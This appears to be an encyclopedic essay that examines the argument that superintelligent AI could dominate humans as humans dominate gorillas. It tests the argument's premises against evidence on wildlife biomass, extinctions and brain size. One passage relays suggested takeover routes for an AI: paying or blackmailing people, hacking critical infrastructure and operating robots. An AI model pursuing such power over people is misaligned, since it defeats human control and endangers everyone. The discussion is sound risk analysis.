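# Human dominance over other species as an analogy for superintelligent AI

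## What is the argument from human dominance, and what must be true for it to work?

Humans decide what happens to most other large animals. People clear the forests that gorillas live in or fence them off as reserves, and shoot elephants or ban the shooting, while neither species has any comparable control over people. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that if humans hold this position because they are more intelligent than other animals, then machines more intelligent than humans might come to hold the same position over humans. This inference is commonly called the *second species argument* or the *gorilla problem*. *Dominance* here means the ability of one species to decide the numbers, habitat and survival of another when their interests conflict. The argument usually concerns *superintelligence*, an AI system or group of AI systems that far exceeds the best humans in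 nearly all mental tasks.

The comparison is older than the electronic computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019), opponents of machinery warn that people will become to machines what "the beasts of the field" are to people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, where he said we should expect machines "to take control" at some stage. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way this could happen. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

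### The main statements

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) attributes human dominance to the brain. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have a "modest advantage in general intelligence". This advantage led them to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and it compounded because each generation built on the work of the one before. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and Bostrom infers that the fate of humans would likewise depend on what a machine superintelligence did. In the first chapter, he writes that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation since the last common ancestor of humans and the great apes produced a great leap in cognitive ability. With it came abstract thought, complex communication and an unmatched capacity to accumulate information over generations.

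Russell coined the phrase "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, Russell writes, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell presents this as a problem to solve and thinks the unease it causes is little guide to what to do. Someone guided only by unease could do little except call for a ban on developing human-level AI, an option Russell strongly dislikes.

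The other name comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of mental tasks a person can). In Ngo's version, humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AI systems will eventually become better than people at the kinds of task people use to maintain that control. If the systems do not want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this argument plausible but concedes that it relies on vague concepts, which the rest of the report tries to make more precise.

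The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a much shorter version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when there is time for only two sentences. A companion line is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

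Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, is about intelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that intelligence made humans the dominant species and that a greater intelligence would surely displace them. They do not think the machine would need to be much more intelligent than humans. In the story in the middle of the book, an AI about as able as a "moderately genius human" is enough, because it can copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work without breaks.

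### The premises

These versions differ in tone and in how much they promise, but most of them share a skeleton:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because of their superior cognition.
3. AI may come to exceed humans in the same respect.
4. So such AI could dominate humans.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out a similar list in 2024, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Their list has a stronger conclusion, that if a cognitively superior "species" arrives, humans *will* lose control of the future and the future will lose most of its value. The comparison with animals does not establish either addition. Moving from "could" to "will" requires evidence that superior cognition wins reliably, and the loss of value depends on what the AI would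 do with its power.

Even the modest conclusion in line 4 does not follow from the first three lines alone. It also needs the premise that a cognitive advantage would work for AI against humans as it worked for humans against animals. Most statements of the argument leave this premise unstated, perhaps because it looks obvious. Differences between the two situations bear on this premise. For example, Bostrom and Carlsmith both point out that humans would be building their own rival.

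The first premise is the least disputed of the four. Grace, Young and Hart explain it in terms of land, saying that when humans and other animals want the same piece, humans tend to get their way. This is a claim about who wins conflicts, and it doesn't imply that a species that wins its conflicts with gorillas can also get rid of rats.

The second premise is a causal claim: cognition must have made humans dominant, and whatever else it relied on must be available to AI as well. Showing that humans are both the cleverest species and the dominant one isn't enough, because other traits could explain their dominance. Bostrom's first chapter lists upright posture and opposable thumbs alongside changes in the brain, though it marks the brain changes as the crucial ones. Even if that is right, hands may also have been necessary. In that case, cognition explains dominance only in a creature that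 already has hands, and an AI would need a substitute for them. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and eventually operate robots, which may or may not be enough.

The third premise depends on the phrase "the same respect". AI Impacts notes the objection that a pocket calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, goes further and argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter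 than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to chimpanzees because they survive only if humans let them.

The reply seems to work against Kelly, because it shows that one creature can be worse than another on some mental dimensions and still hold all the power. But it also means that the argument cannot rely on a general notion of "smarter", so anyone making it has to say which abilities count. Ngo's wording picks out the tasks through which humans keep control. If AI is by definition better than humans at all of those tasks, however, the conclusion is close to true by definition too. All the difficulty then lies in defending the third premise, that AI will become better at those particular tasks, and the comparison with gorillas adds little. The analogy supports the argument only if we can recognise "cognition" without already knowing which species ended up in control.

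### One mind or a whole society

"Cognition" can mean *individual intelligence*, which is what one mind can learn and solve without inherited knowledge and tools. It can also mean the knowledge a whole society holds, which humans owe to *cumulative culture*, the growth of knowledge and technology over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. A ranger who tranquillises a gorilla with a dart gun may well be cleverer than the gorilla, but the ranger did not invent the gun or the drug, and probably could not have.

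The argument fails if it switches from one meaning to the other, which is easy to do. For example, someone might argue that humans dominate gorillas because of what human societies know, that some AI system reasons better than any human being, and that this system could therefore dominate humans. The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because the first is about a civilisation, while the second compares the system with individual people, and no single person ever dominated the gorillas.

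One of two ways to keep the meaning of "cognition" fixed is to use it for individual intelligence throughout. The third premise is then relatively easy to satisfy, since an AI only has to surpass individual people. The second is harder, because it requires that humans came to dominate through individual intelligence. This conflicts with the *cultural explanation*, the claim that human success comes mainly from cumulative culture rather than individual intelligence. Grace, Young and Hart list a version of this claim among their objections.

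If "cognition" instead means what a society collectively knows and can do, the second premise is close to a truism, but the third is hard to defend. The AI would have to outdo human civilisation, with its libraries, laboratories, armies and billions of cooperating people. Bostrom uses this standard when discussing how an AI might take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter of his book, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these, in Bostrom's sense, only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world in that area, so being better than the best human hacker would not be enough.

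Bostrom's explanation of human dominance, however, draws on both meanings. Better brains come first, and culture multiplies what they can do. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, likewise credits the brain with social organisation and the accumulation of scientific and technical advances. The essay treats collective intelligence as something people can improve separately, through scientific journals, the patent system or a larger population. This reasonable position splits the second premise into two claims. The first is that better individual minds made cumulative culture possible, and the second is that cumulative culture brought power. Someone who accepts both can still ask how much of the power to credit to better individual minds.

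Figures in Bostrom's first chapter make it hard to credit human dominance to better brains alone. In early prehistory, humanity needed about a million years to raise its productive capacity enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same increase took two centuries. Today it takes the world economy ninety minutes. That last change is a speed-up of more than a million times in about seven thousand years, and nobody supposes that human brains improved nearly that much. Something other than further improvement in brains therefore drove most of the later growth. For the farming era, Bostrom suggests larger and denser populations, which produced more ideas, spread them more readily and left some people free to specialise. Better brains may still have been the root cause, since a small early difference can have enormous later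 effects. But anyone who measures the value of a better brain by satellites and antibiotics is counting much that brains alone did not supply.

### Three claims of different strength

People who call the analogy strong and people who call it misleading are often judging different claims. The weakest is the *existence claim*: a mental advantage can be large enough to give one species decisive power over another. A single true case establishes it. If humans dominate gorillas because of a difference in cognition (in either sense, so long as the sense stays fixed), then such advantages exist, and nobody can rule out a similar one for AI on principle. Carlsmith's two sentences depend on little more than this. Oxford University Press's description of Bostrom's book contains a cautious form of the claim: if machine brains surpass human brains as human brains surpass those of other animals, the machines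 could be as powerful relative to people as people are to animals. That condition is demanding, and the human case cannot show whether a gap of that size above the human level is possible.

The *scaling claim* is that more intelligence brings more power at every level of intelligence, including levels above the human one. A single pair of species cannot support it, since two points fit a straight line, a plateau or a single jump equally well. It needs comparisons among many species, to see whether power generally rises with intelligence, and a reason to extend the pattern beyond the range found in animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this point in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Davis observes that brain size and complexity grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects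 a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person compares to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish as an example of skill above the human range. One can be sure that it will beat any human player without being able to predict its moves, and they think people can be equally confident about a contest with a superintelligence. The example does show that greater skill can still be an advantage above the human level. But in chess both sides start with equal pieces and follow the same rules, so a player can win only through skill. In a contest for control of land, factories and power stations, one side already has them at the start. Stockfish is therefore decent evidence that more skill keeps helping in a contest of pure thought, but weak evidence about how far thought can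 make up for a poor starting position.

The *speed claim* is that a small change in minds can bring a sudden, large change in power. Bostrom's phrases about a modest advantage and minor changes in the brain suggest this reading, as does the remark that humans arose "swiftly", although swiftly here means within a few million years. Testing the claim requires dates for when human minds changed and when human power grew, and some measure of how small the mental change was. If power grew long after minds changed, the human case gives less reason to expect a sudden jump from AI. Either claim, speed or scaling, could also hold without the other. Power might rise steadily with intelligence and never jump, or it might jump once, when a species first becomes able to build up culture, and then level off.

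### Power and intentions

The argument concerns what AI could do to humans, regardless of what the AI or its makers want. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Russell reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. The argument doesn't require these entities to be hostile, just as humans have power over gorillas whether they protect them in a reserve or cut down their forest.

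A dominant species can also do harm through indifference, without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land for something else. This example is not evidence about whether an AI would be indifferent.

Ngo separates the two issues by breaking the argument into four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they would gain control of humanity's future. At the end of the report, Ngo ranks the claims by confidence, treating each as conditional on the ones before it. Ngo is most confident in the claim about intelligence, then the claim about control, and least confident in the two claims about goals. Ngo therefore has more confidence in the claims closest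 to the comparison with animals than in the claims needed to get from "AI could dominate humans" to "this would be a catastrophe".

The separation is not perfect because, as Ngo points out, intelligence alone did not make humans successful. They also needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". On this view, humans became dominant because they were intelligent and already wanted food, territory and offspring. An AI with the same abilities but no such wants might have the power to dominate and never use it.

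## How far does human dominance reach, and when did it begin?

Human dominance over other species is easiest to check among mammals, because biologists have estimated their total weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and people about 390 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, or three kilograms for each living person, and wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, more than half of which is baleen whales. By these figures, people make up a little over a third of total mammal biomass, livestock nearly three-fifths, and wild mammals between 5 and 6 percent. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) found similar proportions by counting only the carbon in each group.

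The estimate for wild land mammals is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, and other ecologists have disputed it. Luca Santini and colleagues multiplied local population densities by the area each species occupies and got 55 million tonnes from just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answer that researchers mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local density figures tend to be too high. Santini's method would give Australia twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person. The reply looks right about most of the examples it covers, but the dispute matters little here because even 55 million tonnes is only about a twentieth of what people and livestock weigh.

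Weight alone does not establish dominance, since livestock outweigh people and do not rule them. The figures count as evidence because of how they came about. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and domesticated animals combined. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and their animals have grown to 1,100 million. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

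Whales are a good test of how far human dominance reaches, since they are huge and live where people cannot. The total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million now, mainly because of industrial whaling in the mid-twentieth century. Governments banned commercial hunting of the great whales in 1986, but populations have only partly recovered. People were able both to destroy whale populations and to decide to stop, but they have been much better at reducing them than at restoring them. Even some wild species that are doing well are doing so because of people. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* notes that wild boar have benefited from the displacement of wolves.

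### Land and apes

How much land humans control depends on what counts as control. *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains* reports that 14.6 percent of the world's land was strongly modified by 2015, but that about 75 percent was under measurable human pressure. *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) classifies 81 percent as inhabited or used to some degree in 2017. Farmland is probably the best measure of dominance, because farmers decide which species live on their fields. It covers 44 percent of the land that is neither ice nor barren, up from less than 4 percent a thousand years ago, according to *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (Our World in Data, 2024).

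The apes in the gorilla problem have done badly. Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. These counts are rough. The ranges in *Apes Overview* for three of the four subspecies add up to between about 300,000 and 660,000. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* puts western gorillas at around 360,000 and eastern gorillas at possibly fewer than 10,000. The more than eight billion people alive outnumber chimpanzees and gorillas combined by nearly ten thousand to one. A report for CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, lists every great ape species as Endangered or Critically Endangered.

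These numbers support the premise, but the word "decide" in the definition of dominance needs qualifying, because nobody decided that there should be 460,000 chimpanzees. Farmers, loggers, miners and poachers reduced the population, as did disease, while other people worked to protect it. Humans have power over chimpanzees in the sense that chimpanzees cannot stop any of this, but that doesn't mean humanity acts as a single group with one plan for them.

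### Where control stops

Measured by weight, humans do not dominate smaller organisms as they do large animals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that termites weigh about as much as people, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill. Arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) weigh more than fifteen times as much as people. Bacteria weigh over a thousand times as much, although that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

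Little of this counts against human dominance, because most of these organisms are not in conflict with people. About 90 percent of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where people have no use for the space. The better test is the small organisms that people do want to get rid of, and people have a poor record against those. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria, which mosquitoes carry, still killed about 600,000 people in 2023. Farmers have fought weeds since farming began. Rats live in nearly every large city, on food and shelter that people unintentionally provide.

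Small organisms are hard to control for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. They are numerous, hide well, and breed fast enough to replace their losses. They also evolve resistance. A poison that kills 99 percent of an insect population leaves behind the insects best able to survive it, and their offspring inherit that ability. Elephants have none of these defences. They are easy to find and have one calf every few years, so hunters can kill them faster than they reproduce.

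People can eliminate pests from particular regions. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned bait over South Georgia, a remote South Atlantic island where ships had brought rats, and surveyors declared it free of rodents in 2018. People then have to keep the pests from returning. Governments drove the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, out of North America and most of Central America by releasing vast numbers of sterile males, but it had returned to Mexico by late 2024.

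Humans have deliberately eradicated only two infectious diseases worldwide, smallpox and rinderpest, a viral disease that killed cattle. Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication because it had no animal host, its rash made patients easy to find, and one dose of a cheap, freeze-dried vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers traced cases and vaccinated the people around them, in a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest also had a vaccine that gave long-lasting immunity, and a version that survived without refrigeration let herders and local animal-health workers vaccinate cattle in remote areas. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and rinderpest was officially declared eradicated in 2011.

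Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, almost two centuries before humans eradicated the disease. They had the essential idea but still lacked the necessary manufacturing, transport, records and cooperation between states, so it is hard to credit the eradication to individual intelligence. No one could have eradicated the virus in 1800, yet it was gone by 1980, which suggests that the limits of human control are not fixed and that other viruses may also be eradicated.

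Humans therefore dominate large, slow-breeding, visible animals almost completely, but small, fast-breeding ones only in some places and for limited periods. This limit may not matter much for the second species argument, since humans are large, visible and slow to breed. They are also far more numerous and widespread than any great ape.

### A timeline

Most of the evidence so far is recent. The longer record runs roughly as follows.

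- **About 930,000 to 813,000 years ago (disputed).** Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, used the genomes of living people to infer that our ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals. The geneticists Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song have since argued that the result is probably a statistical artefact.
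- **About 300,000 years ago.** *Homo sapiens* appears, by the date in *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*.
- **About 50,000 to 3,000 years ago.** Around half of the large land mammal species die out, with humans contributing, according to Bar-On and colleagues.
- **About 12,000 years ago.** People already live on 72.5 percent of the land, in the reconstruction by Ellis and colleagues.
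- **About 11,000 years ago.** Farming begins. *Circling the drain* puts the human population at about four million, and other estimates for the period run from one to ten million.
- **About 9,000 and 5,000 years ago.** The first large settlements appear, and later the first writing.
- **1700.** There are about 600 million people, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.
- **About 1800 to today.** Industry spreads, and the population grows from one billion to more than eight billion.

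The bottleneck deserves little weight as evidence, because there are serious doubts about the statistics and it would have happened long before *Homo sapiens*. If it was real, ancestors with brains much larger than a chimpanzee's remained close to extinction for over a hundred thousand years, and their intelligence brought them little security.

### Chapman's objection

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses the early part of this timeline to argue against the second species argument. In a passage from his book *Better without AI* that appears in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees." Technologies that made a big difference began to build up only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The industrial revolution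 then increased human power enormously, again with no matching improvement in innate intelligence. As with Bostrom's figures for economic growth, better brains alone cannot explain the change.

Figures for population, land and wildlife all fit the view that human dominance is recent. *Homo sapiens* spent about 96 percent of its history without farms, and at the end of that time it numbered perhaps four million, only two to four times the historical number of chimpanzees. Most of the growth in farmland came in the last thousand years, and in 1850 wild mammals still weighed as much in total as people and their domestic animals. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that total human movement, measured as body mass times distance travelled, has risen by 4,000 percent since the industrial revolution. Cars and motorcycles now account for about 65 percent of that movement.

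The claim that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees is much harder to defend, at least for the last 50,000 years. Wild chimpanzees live only in equatorial Africa. Ellis and colleagues estimate that by 12,000 years ago people lived in more than 90 percent of both temperate and tropical woodland and in about a third of the tundra. Their method counts any population above zero, and four million people spread over that area comes to only about one person for every 25 square kilometres. Still, no other ape had spread nearly as far, and people could not have survived in the tundra without clothing, fire and shelter. One participant in the LessWrong discussion adds that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking, grinding and other learned ways of preparing food.

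Early humans may also have had power over other species in the sense that matters most here. Our World in Data cites estimates that wild land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million by 10,000 years ago. The total today is 20 million, so almost a third of the loss came before farming had spread far. These prehistoric figures are weak, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes people who repeat them for ignoring the uncertainty. There is a separate dispute over how much of the early loss hunters caused. But if hunters with spears did wipe out giant animals on several continents, Chapman's "few thousand years" is too short by tens of thousands of years.

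When human brains became modern is also uncertain. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) that brains were already as large as ours 300,000 years ago, but reached their present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. If the change in shape came with a change in ability, which nobody has shown, much of Chapman's lag would disappear, though modern minds would still predate farming by more than twenty thousand years.

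Part of the objection still holds. Human power grew in at least two stages. Before farming, humans spread widely and perhaps caused many extinctions. After farming began, their numbers and control over land increased enormously. Better brains might explain the first stage, but they can't explain the timing of the second. This doesn't affect the existence claim, since humans do dominate gorillas now, however long it took. But it counts against the speed claim, because a gain in power that took tens of thousands of years wasn't sudden.

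The obvious reply to Chapman is that chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and did not invent farming, so something about humans must have made the later growth possible, even if it needed time to take effect. A participant in the LessWrong discussion wonders whether that something was partly luck, and whether chimpanzees might eventually have built cities if humans had never existed. This is hard to rule out with only one species to go on. But people in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming separately, all within several thousand years of the end of the last Ice Age. One lucky group would not produce that pattern. It suggests that people everywhere already had the ability to farm, and that a warmer and steadier climate let them use it.

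## Do cleverer animals generally dominate less clever ones?

Chimpanzees don't have the kind of power over less clever animals that people have over chimpanzees, as the LessWrong user gjm points out in the post that opens *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. They share parts of Africa with lions and leopards, which quite often kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape the land to suit themselves. The scaling claim, that more intelligence brings more power at every level, implies that chimpanzees should have such power. gjm, who disclaims any expertise, knew of no general rule that the cleverest species in an area controls the others, or is even safe from them. Without such a rule, the argument from humans and chimpanzees has "a sample size of 1".

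AI Impacts lists a similar objection, that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them in any sense. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better example because they come into conflict, which elephants and moths rarely do. Even so, a leopard has claws, long canine teeth and good night vision, so comparing a single pair of species cannot isolate the effect of intelligence. Cases that favour the cleverer animal have the same problem. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys became scarce, but many less clever predators also reduce the numbers of their prey.

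A better test would compare many species and adjust for body size, diet and ancestry. No one seems to have ranked species by dominance in this way, but biologists have often asked whether animals with bigger brains survive better. If big brains did not even help animals survive, it would be odd to expect them to bring power over other species.

### Brain size and survival

People have released mammals outside their native ranges for centuries, and the results amount to a crude experiment. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected about 440 such releases, involving 66 species, and counted a release as a success if it led to a lasting population. Species with larger brains for their body weight succeeded more often, while absolute brain size made no difference. The coefficient in their final model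 implies that doubling relative brain size multiplies the odds of success by at least 1.8. About 77 percent of all releases succeeded, so a doubling would raise a typical species' chance to 86 percent or more. The number of animals released was a stronger predictor than relative brain size.

Sol and other colleagues had already found the same pattern in birds in 2005, using more than 600 introductions around the world. But it does not hold for all animals. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that John Drake found no effect of brain size among 39 introduced fish species, whose success depended on fecundity and parental care. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of behaviour on islands, lists a similar result for 40 species of crows and ravens, whose brain size did not predict their ability to colonise islands. Crows and ravens all have large brains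 for birds, so their brain sizes may vary too little for an effect to show.

For mammals living today, a large brain looks more like a handicap. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) compared 474 species using path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from effects that run through other traits. They found that larger brains increase extinction risk indirectly, through other traits. They found no direct effect of brain size on a species' place on the Red List, the standard ranking of extinction risk, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

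The indirect effect was clearer. Mammals with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both traits are linked to a higher risk of extinction. Like elephants, such species probably breed too slowly to replace the animals lost to hunting. Among the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit, late weaning and long pregnancy were also linked to higher risk. Primates, the closest relatives of humans, fared worst. Among them, larger brains were linked to higher risk even after the researchers had allowed for slow breeding and low population density.

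These disadvantages also existed before the modern world. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19 percent fewer offspring than those bred for small brains. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses nearly 20 percent of its energy. In *The role of brain size on mammalian population densities*, González-Suárez, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2021) found that among 656 land mammals, those with larger brains tend to live at lower densities, most clearly in primates and carnivores. They had considered that cleverer animals might find more food and so live at higher densities, but the extra food a larger brain needs seems to outweigh this advantage.

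Evidence from extinct mammals suggests a different answer. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. This wave of extinctions wiped out most of the giant Ice Age animals, and humans probably played some part in it. The researchers estimated brain size from the volume of the skull cavity. In the simplest comparison, the surviving species had brains 83 percent larger than those of extinct species of similar weight. The difference was 53 percent after they allowed for differences between the main groups of mammals, and 14 percent after they fully corrected for ancestry.

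The drop from 83 to 14 percent matters because relatives share much besides brain size. Giant ground sloths, giant relatives of armadillos and the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon* all had small brains, but they also lived in the Americas or Australia, where extinctions were especially severe and the animals had never met humans. The smallest figure is therefore probably the fairest. Body weight also predicted which species died out much better than brain size did. A model with only body weight and ancestry accounted for about 81 percent of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84 percent.

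Large brains seem to have helped animals survive in the Ice Age but to hurt them now, a change the biologist Eric Abelson blames on people. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports his finding that over the past 40 million years a large brain lowered the odds of extinction for most carnivores, though it made little difference to the biggest ones. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports his finding that among living mammals, larger-brained species are more often endangered. This fits if behavioural flexibility helps animals cope with droughts and new predators but not with guns and chainsaws. It also means that intelligence has given animals little protection from a dominant species in the period when they have most needed it.

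All of this depends on relative brain size being a fair measure of intelligence, which is doubtful. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) did find, in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, that brain size predicts problem-solving in songbirds. But *Bird brains* reports that songbird and parrot brains hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. And Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007), whom Sol and colleagues cite, concluded that absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates better than relative size does. Absolute size made no difference to introduced mammals. A better measure of intelligence might reveal a stronger link with survival than these studies found, or no link at all.

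The evidence fairly consistently indicates that a larger brain is one of several traits that affect how well a species does, and that the number of animals, their body size and how fast they breed often matter more. None of the studies comes close to showing that the cleverer species takes control.

### Winning without bigger brains

Ants are the best example of success by a route other than cleverness. They live on land everywhere outside the polar regions, and Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, credit this to their highly cooperative colonies, their partnerships with other species, and their readily evolving bodies and diets. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the arthropods in the world's soil have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes. Ants make up around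 a tenth of that, or about 20 million tonnes. All wild land mammals together weigh about the same with their water included, so ants weigh considerably more when both are measured the same way.

Ant species have often evolved larger colonies while putting fewer nutrients into each worker. In *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species to measure the cuticle, the hard outer layer that protects an ant and takes scarce nutrients to build. The cuticle made up between 6.6 and 35 percent of a worker's body. Workers in species with larger colonies had less cuticle for their size, but they were not smaller. A colony that puts fewer nutrients into cuticle can raise more workers, and workers in a large colony need less of it because they defend one another. The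 researchers could not firmly establish whether the larger colonies or the reduced cuticle came first.

Large colonies also divide up their work. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues found that larger colonies favoured the evolution of more kinds of specialised worker (*Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, 2024). Leafcutter ants even farm, growing fungus on cut leaves in colonies of millions, though no individual ant understands farming in any human sense.

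Ants do not rule over elephants, so they are not an example of dominance without intelligence. Leafcutter ants also acquired farming through natural selection over millions of years, and they cannot switch to a new crop in a generation as people can. But ants weaken the case that humans succeeded because of their brains, since humans also live in huge cooperating groups with specialised workers. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks intelligence and cooperation both matter, and can imagine ants winning if they had bigger brains.

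Another participant doubts that cleverness decides even direct contests. People who expect the cleverer side to win often have chess in mind, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but animals that fight over food or mates can both get hurt. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied such fights in 1973 with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a prize worth V. "Hawks" fight for it, "doves" back down when they face a hawk, and when two hawks meet, the loser suffers an injury of severity C. If C is greater than V, the share of hawks in the population settles at V/C. If C is four times V, for example, a quarter of the animals would be hawks.

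When two rivals can do each other serious harm, the more stubborn one can beat the cleverer one. If two drivers are heading for each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, a rational opponent has no good option except to swerve. This applies less to people and gorillas, because gorillas cannot do serious harm to people who clear a forest. Whether humans could do serious harm to an AI in a conflict is a separate question.

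### The threshold reply

People who find the second species argument convincing can accept nearly all of this. They can say that intelligence gives a species a modest advantage, and sometimes none, until the species is able to build up technology, and that the advantage then becomes enormous. Chimpanzees and leopards are both below that threshold, so the difference in intelligence between them matters little. gjm similarly thinks that there is probably a "qualitative difference" between humans and other animals, and that animals on the cleverer side of it beat those on the other.

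A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each generation of a species discovers ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, knowledge levels off at 20 techniques. At 90 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99 percent it reaches 1,000. If nothing is lost, it never levels off. Doubling the number of discoveries only doubles the total. A modest improvement in how well animals learn from one another could therefore greatly increase what a species knows if it already retains most of its knowledge, but would make little difference to a species that forgets nearly everything.

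Participants in the discussion disagree about what the threshold was. One proposes the accumulation of knowledge across generations, another making better weapons than other animals have by nature, and a third artificial shelter and food storage. The participant who favours weapons adds that a large brain would not be worth having in a world where other animals were too well armed and there was no metal for guns. Another replies that a bow and arrow would be enough. The University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest*, which describes the work on population density, treats humans as an exception because farming and imported food let them live in large numbers almost anywhere. These suggestions imply different dates, from tens of thousands of years ago or more for weapons to about 11,000 years ago for farming.

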